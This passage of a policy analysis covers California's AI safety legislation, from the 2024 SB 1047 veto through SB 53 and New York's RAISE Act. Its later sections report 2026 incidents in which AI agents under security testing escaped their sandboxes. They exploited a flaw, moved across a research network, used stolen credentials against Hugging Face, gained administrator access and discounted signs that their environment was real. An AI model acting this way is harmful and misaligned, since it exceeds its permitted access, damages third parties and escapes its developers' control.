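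Political scientists call this low salience, when people hold an opinion but don't care enough to act or vote on it. AIPI, which had reason to stress the public's concern, acknowledged at the time that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics" because its effects had so far been moderate. The veto also came five weeks before a presidential election, when few voters were thinking about a state technology bill.

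SB 1047 would have spread its benefits across millions of people and concentrated its costs on a few companies. If it had cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand, for example, it would have been worth $100 million a year, or about $2.60 for each of California's 39 million residents. If five companies had each paid $10.8 million a year to comply, the high estimate from earlier, the law would have been worth nearly twice what it cost. But no resident would have had a financial reason to spend even an hour on the bill, while each company would have had a reason to spend millions on stopping it. The real numbers could be very different, but the imbalance would remain unless the disaster seemed likely or close.

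The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, whose birthday party at the French Laundry restaurant had embarrassed Governor Newsom during the pandemic. Y Combinator, another opponent, hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor. Newsom's veto despite polls favoring the bill does not show that the lobbying changed his mind.

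Newsom also had little to fear from voters. He had won his second term in 2022 and could not run for governor again. A veto could have hurt him in a later campaign if voters remembered it, but none of the published polls shows that anyone would have voted differently because of it. He could also defend the veto by pointing to the other AI bills he had just signed and to his veto message, which called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. Most of the polls measured little more than general support for regulating AI, and a voter with that view might have thought Newsom agreed.

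Public support probably mattered more in the legislature than with the governor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told KQED that AI regulation was "polling at astronomical rates". Polls like these give legislators a reason to vote yes and a response to lobbyists. But after supporters had won the nine committee and floor votes they needed, opponents only had to persuade the governor to veto the bill.

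### Opinion by late 2026

Americans have since become more worried about AI. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in each. In August 2024, Rosenblatt had found the reverse among California's likely voters, with 33 percent positive and 26 percent negative, although his client had an interest in that result.

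The five surveys matter because they produced the same answer to different questions. In 2024, by contrast, changing the description of SB 1047 turned majority support into plurality opposition. General unease about AI now looks much more stable than opinion about any one bill, and a legislator would be unwise to treat the two as the same. Who commissioned a poll still matters when it concerns a particular law. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, announced in June that 56 percent of those it surveyed in Representative Jay Obernolte's California district opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk.

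On 28 July 2026, a week after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, staff at the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who copied the list that day, counted 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office (2026).

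In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduced an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the signers made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI, and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind lab. OpenAI had 350 signers, more than twenty times the 15 it had in 2024, but the company had also grown so much that the share of its staff who signed may only have doubled or tripled.

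The two letters also asked for different things. The 2024 signers endorsed a particular law that their employers would have had to obey, while the 2026 signers wanted the ability to slow down later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that many of the 2026 signers did not want a pause. Signing was also easier in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and Dario Amodei signed it. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, also signed. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

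In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop, but Axios did not say how many held either view. Staff were also debating whether to keep such models for internal use only, though SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would have covered internal use too. By contrast, the employees who signed in September 2024 had been confident that companies could test for severe dangers and guard against them.

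## Three explanations of the veto

Newsom vetoed a bill that most legislators and most polled voters supported, and people who followed the fight disagree about why. Some think industry and senior Democrats blocked a popular bill. Others think the bill was badly designed or came too early, and that a better one could pass. Still others think the veto was a personal choice by a governor with national ambitions and a dislike of novel regulation, and that another governor might have signed the bill. These explanations overlap, because pressure works best on a politician who already partly agrees. But each implies that something different would have to change before a binding rule could become law.

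### Industry and party leaders blocked a popular bill

Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to "a tech industry pressure campaign". Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argued that Newsom had presidential ambitions and was unwilling to risk them by alienating rich Democratic donors. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, also blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

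The bill's opponents had good access to the governor. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reported that they included Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, and that they hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. Conway and more than half a dozen other technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Before a key vote, Zoe Lofgren personally urged state legislators to reject the bill. Nancy Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, praised him on X less than an hour after the veto. KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied Newsom's office heavily during the month he had to decide.

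Companies' reported lobbying spending is less impressive than these connections. California requires companies to disclose their total lobbying spending each quarter but not how much they spent on each bill, so every figure below covers everything the company lobbied on. The figures come from the Los Angeles Times, LAist, and two analyses by the nonprofit news organization CalMatters: CalMatters (2024) and *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

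| Company | Period in 2024 | Reported lobbying | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | January–June | Nearly $800,000 together | Covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies |
| Google | July–September | Over $10.7 million | $9.75 million went to two associations |
| Meta | July–September | Nearly $366,000 | Meta was also fighting bills to fund journalism |
| Amazon | July–September | Over $918,000 | The journalism bills affected Amazon too |
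| OpenAI | Full year | Nearly $140,000 | Its first year of lobbying the state |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Full year | Below $300,000 | Inferred, because $300,000 in 2025 was its record |
| Anthropic | Full year | None | First reported lobbying costs in 2025 |

Google reported $10.7 million in lobbying spending that quarter, the largest quarterly total any organization had reported in a decade. Of that, $9.75 million went to two associations that ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for all of Google's other lobbying, including its opposition to SB 1047.

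Excluding spending on the journalism campaign, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz together reported spending at most about $2.6 million on lobbying across all issues up to the veto. CalMatters (2025) put total spending on lobbying the state that year at a record $540 million. The Service Employees International Union, whose California council supported SB 1047, reported nearly $3.4 million. The comparison is rough, because trade associations also lobbied against the bill and the state's data count some payments twice, but it gives little support to the idea that opponents outspent everyone else. If they won by pressure, it was probably through personal access and the prospect of future donations, which lobbying reports do not measure.

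Judging by share prices, investors do not seem to have expected the bill to cost large technology companies much. Astral Codex Ten noted that shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq. The day before, prediction markets had given the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law. If investors had expected it to cost those four companies 3 percent of their value, the veto should have lifted their shares about 1 percent more than the index. This test cannot detect small costs, and it leaves out startups. Venture capitalists also worried about the precedent the bill would set. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz warned about it in June, according to Pluribus News.

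The main problem with this explanation is that the same pressure failed in the legislature, where the companies and Lofgren also lobbied but both houses passed the bill. Newsom had also signed laws the industry disliked. That September he approved limits on "addictive feeds" for minors over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which also opposed SB 1047. Industry opposition may have been necessary for the veto, but it was not enough by itself.

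### The bill was badly designed or premature

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argued that SB 1047 became a "lightning rod" partly because of its first draft. They pointed to its perjury penalties, which they thought arguably unnecessary, and to unfamiliar legal language that could have had far-reaching effects on open models. They advised supporters to tailor later bills more carefully but keep a mandatory minimum of transparency and care, and they saw promise in outside audits. Dean Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules, and thought that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible.

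Newsom's remarks before the veto fit this account. On 17 September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Fortune, 2024). He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical" (Bloomberg, *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill*, 2024).

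The bills Newsom signed show what he meant by "surgical." On the day of the veto, his office announced that he had signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, though *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists 18. Half of them deal with fake or altered images, voices and election material. Only two put duties on AI developers as such. One requires them to publish information about their training data, and the other to label generated content and offer tools to detect it.

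Of the AI bills Newsom signed, SB 896 was the closest in subject to SB 1047. It requires the state's emergency services office to study threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. Newsom was willing to have the state study catastrophic risk, but he signed nothing that required developers to prevent a catastrophe. This is better evidence that he thought binding duties were premature than that he objected to how SB 1047 was drafted.

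The design argument has other weaknesses. By mid-August Wiener had removed the perjury penalties and replaced the unfamiliar standard with one of reasonable care, but few opponents changed their minds. Astral Codex Ten doubted that there was a hidden group of opponents who would have accepted a slightly weaker version.

The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill to require human operators in heavy driverless trucks, explaining that its backers had not accepted amendments he had offered. If Newsom wanted a better version of SB 1047, he had several months to ask for one, but he did not claim to have offered amendments to it, and Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticism earlier.

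### Newsom made a personal choice

Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for someone considering a presidential run in the next four to eight years. Mowshowitz listed presidential ambitions, lobbying and sincere worry about the industry as three likely motives. Astral Codex Ten reassured supporters that only "one specific governor vetoed one specific bill".

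Newsom made the decision sound personal. At the Salesforce conference, he stood backstage while two leaders in AI argued for and against the bill in front of him. He told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome of this kind of bill "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking or trying to look open-minded, since Politico called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year.

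Newsom's history suggests he leaned toward a veto from the start. He was mayor of San Francisco before becoming governor, the founders of Google attended his wedding, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to his oldest child. He had vetoed a similar bill on driverless trucks in 2023. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, said his "favorite word is 'innovation'".

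Some of Newsom's reasons for the veto would have applied to any governor. California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and swings in the technology industry had recently helped turn a large budget surplus into a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill the industry opposed.

Newsom also did not veto bills unusually often. In 2024 he rejected 189 of 1,206 bills, or 15.7 percent. *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (Micheli 2025) put the average over 42 years at 17.4 percent. Newsom's yearly rate ranged from 8 to 16.5 percent, close to the 10 to 15 percent of Jerry Brown's second period in office and far below Arnold Schwarzenegger's 22 to 35 percent. An analysis by Micheli, a lobbyist who tracks the legislature, attributed 27 percent of the 2024 vetoes to disagreements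 over policy, which makes SB 1047 one of about fifty such bills. Any habit of rejecting regulation must therefore have been narrower than a general readiness to veto. The truck vetoes fit a dislike of rules that restrict a technology before it has done visible harm, while the laws he signed on deepfakes and children's social media dealt with harms voters could already see.

It is hard to judge whether another governor would have signed SB 1047. In May 2024 Jared Polis of Colorado signed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems despite his reservations, while Ned Lamont of Connecticut threatened to veto a similar bill, which then died. Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to weaken it. All three are Democrats, and none governed a state with as much to lose as California from a dispute with the AI industry. These few cases suggest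 that a different Democratic governor of California might well have signed the bill, but probably not without demanding changes.

The ambition theory also assumes that the veto helped Newsom nationally, although respondents to a national poll had favored the bill. The theory holds only if he cared more about donors, who were following the bill closely, than about voters, most of whom were not.

### Why the legislature did not override

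The legislature could have overridden the veto whatever the governor's motives were. SB 1047 had won the two-thirds majority needed for an override in the Senate, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the required 54. At least 14 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats had not voted for the bill, so supporters could have found the six votes within the governor's own party.

But legislators almost never try to override a veto. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both houses with enough votes for an override. By that count, SB 1047 was one of the 19 that had not, but legislators did not override the other 170 vetoes either. The last override was in 1979.

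One of those 170 was another Wiener bill, which would have licensed the companies that negotiate drug prices between insurers and manufacturers. It passed 70–0 in the Assembly and 38–2 in the Senate, and Newsom vetoed it the day before SB 1047. Wiener called this "a really, deeply bad veto" but did not call for an override, because in the Capitol, he said, "veto overrides just don't happen". Six more votes for SB 1047 would almost certainly not have changed the outcome.

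Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at three California universities, told CalMatters that governors punish members who vote to override them by vetoing more of their bills. Thad Kousser of the University of California, San Diego, thought that legislators often like to let the governor kill a bill so they do not have to vote against it. If he is right, the 48 votes may overstate how much the Assembly wanted SB 1047, because members who expected a veto could please supporters with little political risk. That possibility weakens the claim that industry overruled a determined legislature, though it does not explain why Newsom agreed to take the blame.

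### What each explanation predicts

The three accounts differ more clearly about the future than about September 2024.

| Later event | If industry and party leaders blocked the bill | If the bill was flawed or premature | If Newsom made a personal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators pass a narrower bill | It becomes law if it drops what companies opposed | It becomes law if it corrects the flaws | He signs it if it suits his politics |
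| Evidence of danger grows | Little changes unless companies split or lose influence | Binding duties return | Little changes unless voters also become alarmed |
| A new governor takes office | Little changes, because the donors remain | Little changes | Binding duties may return |
| Companies spend more on politics | Money keeps deciding outcomes | Money matters less than drafting and evidence | Money matters if the governor needs donors |

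A narrower law would be consistent with any of these explanations, so the useful evidence is what it leaves out. If it drops size thresholds and covers small models and risky uses, it addresses the objections in Newsom's veto message. If it keeps the size threshold but drops audits, shutdown duties and the ban on dangerous releases, it addresses the companies' objections instead. A second veto of a much weaker bill would point toward Newsom himself, who has been willing to repeat vetoes. In 2025 he rejected six bills that he had already vetoed once, according to CalMatters.

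Companies spend more on politics when they feel threatened, so a rise in political spending after 2024 would not by itself show that money decides outcomes. It would be stronger evidence if legislators whom companies targeted lost their seats, or if others changed their votes to avoid being targeted.

The timing of any return to binding duties is more informative, because new evidence arrived while Newsom was still governor. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their testing environments, he ordered state agencies to draft safety rules and revived the "kill switch" idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). By December he was planning another order to speed up new rules before Xavier Becerra succeeded him (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). This suggests that he had thought such rules premature,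 rather than that he had a fixed dislike of them. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that he acted from ambition. Public fear of AI had grown along with the evidence, so a governor preparing to run for president would have had reason to change his position whether or not the incidents had persuaded him.

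## SB 53, the weaker law that passed a year later

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener kept SB 1047's compute threshold and safety plan but dropped almost every requirement that could have delayed a model. The provisions he dropped, and who asked him to drop them, are some of the best evidence about why the first bill failed.

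### The experts Newsom convened

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They released a draft for public comment in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

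Newsom had asked for evidence, and some of it came from the companies. The Assembly's privacy committee, which quoted the report at length, cited two examples. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Both companies had disclosed this voluntarily and could have stopped doing so.

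The group called its approach "trust but verify", and made five main recommendations:

- developers should disclose the risks they find, what they do about them and how they justify releasing a model;
- independent evaluators should assess models too, because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks;
- developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to;
- lawmakers should consider protecting employees who report dangerous conduct in good faith, even if the conduct breaks no law;
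- lawmakers should be able to change the threshold, and also what it measures.

The argument for disclosure drew on the examples of tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and energy companies, whose simulations had predicted serious harm. The group thought that independent assessment of the energy companies' findings could have helped governments limit the damage. This reasoning supports outside checks as well as disclosure, because a company can disclose only what it has looked for.

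The experts thought training compute might work best as a simple first filter for finding developers who deserved a closer look. They advised against thresholds based on company size. Small firms can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and a size threshold could catch a large firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

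The report did not endorse a particular bill, but a bill that followed all its recommendations would have included some form of outside assessment and avoided revenue thresholds. The final SB 53 has a revenue threshold and does not require outside assessment.

### How the audit duty came and went

SB 53 began as a modest bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in that form. On 8 July 2025, three weeks after the experts reported, Wiener added requirements to publish a safety plan, report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. The amended bill did not require audits.

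The Assembly's privacy committee persuaded Senator Scott Wiener to add an audit requirement to the bill at its hearing on 16 July. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its own safety plan and whether any part of the plan was too unclear for an outsider to tell, but not whether the plan was any good. The committee compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams, but accepted that few qualified auditors existed and gave the market four years to grow.

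By 5 September, legislators had removed the audit requirement and much else that the committee had added or approved in July. The committee's September analysis said they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | After the July hearing | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Company says whether it can shut down models it controls | No mention |
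| Revenue that brings the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
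| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on intent and danger | $1 million per violation |

The change to penalties was a concession on the worst violations, but it also removed protections for minor ones. The maximum for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Under the July version, a company that unknowingly published a document late, without endangering anyone, would have owed at most $10,000, and nothing for a first violation corrected within 30 days. The final text has no separate limit for small mistakes and no grace period, although the penalty must reflect how severe the violation is.

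The Assembly passed the final text 45–7 and the Senate accepted it 29–8. SB 1047 had passed 48–16 and 30–9, so by these counts the milder bill received fewer votes both for and against in each house.

### The two texts compared

The comparison below sets the final text of SB 1047 against the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
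|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage from certain causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
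| Safety plan | Adopt before training, publish and follow; the plan must meet a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow; the company sets its own standards |
| Testing | Assess each model before use or release | No minimum tests; publish summaries of the assessments the company's plan calls for |
| Unsafe models | No use or release while an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
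| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, usually only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
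| Damages and court orders | The attorney general could seek both | Civil penalties only, though other laws still apply |
| Cloud providers | Identity checks on large customers and the ability to cut them off | No duties |

SB 53 is clearer than SB 1047 about how to count training compute. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and the original training of any earlier model the developer builds on. The law also has no minimum training cost, so falling hardware prices do not shrink its coverage.

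SB 53 still misses efficient models. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, SB 53 does not require transparency reports for those models. Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but the law requires its safety plan to cover only its frontier models. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them.

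The penalties are harder to compare than the table suggests. For the imaginary company whose model cost $200 million in computing, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Under SB 53 it is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. But SB 53 allows a fine if that company skips a promised test and nobody is harmed, which SB 1047 would not have done. SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but faces no fine under the act if it does not.

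### What a developer must still do

SB 53's main binding rule requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it then does, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages models used inside the company.

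With each new frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it is following its framework, although a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not a violation.

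SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding without deciding what the company must promise. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test, before every release, whether volunteers can use the model to get closer to making a pathogen. A competitor is about to launch, and the test would take six weeks. If the company skips the test, it breaks the law, and it probably breaks the law again if its transparency report implies that it ran the test. But it can legally rewrite the framework, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The only consequence would be any embarrassment the explanation causes.

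SB 1047 would have closed that route, in theory, because a weaker plan could have fallen short of reasonable care. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a Future of Life Institute index that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 can make a company explain such a change but cannot stop it.

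### Who took which side this time

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, writing that the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading companies already followed. It also warned that without a law, labs with more powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The retreat from pause commitments suggests this concern was justified, though SB 53 protects disclosure much better than it protects the commitments.

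OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. The law includes a limited version of this idea, allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the signed law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz still criticized it for regulating how companies develop models.

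Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors for SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Unions backed the bill again, and the University of California supported it.

Most of the trade associations softened their position without supporting the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further, while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The first three groups thanked Wiener for his changes and then asked for:

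- duties based on a model's risk, whoever developed it;
- a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified;
- fewer reports about internal use, which they thought hackers or foreign governments might steal;
- no special whistleblower rules for one industry;
- at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

Their first request quoted the governor's experts accurately and identified a real inconsistency between the bill and the report. But it was hard to reconcile with the 2024 campaign, when opponents had warned at length about the burden on startups, because applying the full duties to every developer of a risky model would have extended the law to smaller companies.

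### A careful design or a cheap one

SB 53 supports the view that a well-designed bill can pass. Wiener waited for the experts, adopted much of their advice and negotiated with the governor's office, which he had failed to do the year before. He told KQED that they had worked hard to produce a bill that was meaningful "and that he [Newsom] would sign". The law also partly addresses Newsom's complaint about a lack of evidence by requiring companies to produce some.

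But SB 53 does not address the veto message's other objections. It keeps the compute threshold, applies regardless of where people use a model, and adds a revenue test that the governor's own experts had advised against.

The deletions fit the companies' objections much better. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks as an industry best practice. For those companies, the added burden was mostly the risk of being held to what they had written.

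The audit requirement lasted less than two months, although the experts had recommended independent assessment and the committee had argued for it. Auditors would have started work in 2030, could not have delayed a release, and would only have checked whether a company followed its own plan. It seems that no bill nearly as strict as SB 1047 could have passed in California in 2025, and probably none that let an outsider check a company's work.

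That makes SB 53 poor evidence that better drafting would have saved the rest of SB 1047. The law is still more than a token gesture, because its rule that companies must keep their published safety promises is new, and the trade associations thought it worth opposing.

### New York's RAISE Act moves closer

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The version that the California committee described that summer was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It required independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

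Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, which they did in early 2026. The revised act applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue, no longer bans unreasonably risky releases, and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, so its law is somewhat stricter than California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

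Hochul, who had a different career from Newsom's and a different relationship to Silicon Valley, removed nearly the same provisions. This is some evidence against the third explanation of the veto, that it reflected Newsom's personal preferences. The two cases are not fully independent, because Hochul had California's law to copy and companies preferred a single standard.

### The first year of compliance

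The first dispute over the law came five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

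OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. It acknowledged that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy, so it relied on substitutes. Calvin, by then at Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. A law that holds companies to the frameworks they write gives them some reason to write vaguely. The audit provision that legislators deleted would have required an independent auditor to point out such passages, starting in 2030.

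In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

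OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how those practices fit particular regulations. That might be a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, where the older framework gave Astra its highest rating, but it is a weak one for loss of control, which the older framework does not assess at all, according to the Midas Project. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control, the law required it to publish a summary of the result, and if it did not, it seems to have broken its own framework.

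A fine would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. The maximum would be $3 million if a court found one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier separately. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

Incident reporting failed more publicly in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own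 test.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state, mainly because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. KQED attributed this partly to an exception for safety evaluations, but that exception applies only to models that deceive their developer during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The July 2025 draft might well have required a report, because it counted a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property. Legislators had removed that wording ten months before the break-in.

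The public also knows little about the incidents that companies did have to report, because the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. In late August, after the break-in, OpenAI asked California for more regulation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

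California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

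SB 53 penalizes companies that make misleading statements or break their safety policies, yet the complaint names California's unfair competition law and an 1872 public nuisance provision on its first page. A judge can order a company to end a public nuisance, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines of up to $1 million. SB 1047 would itself have let the attorney general seek a court order, even before anyone was harmed.

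## California's return to audits and shutdown powers in 2026

Bonta sued OpenAI while much of the state government was changing its mind about binding rules. Within four months of the Hugging Face break-in, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI, ordered officials to study a "kill switch", and published recommendations that were stricter in several ways than the bill he had vetoed but had not become binding by 5 December 2026.

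### What the agents did

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. The complaint also describes intrusions by OpenAI's agents into databases of code that many applications rely on, public information websites, and foreign government databases holding health records. In another case, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

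Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic (September 2026) disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN (August 2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed a case, and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had done the same.

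Nobody has reported deaths or damage on the scale of SB 1047's "critical harm", but the incidents changed the debate. In 2024 several trade groups had called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical", and Newsom had spoken of separating demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. Opponents could no longer call it hypothetical that a model might break into strangers' computers without being told to, because by September 2026 four of the largest developers had acknowledged that this had happened.

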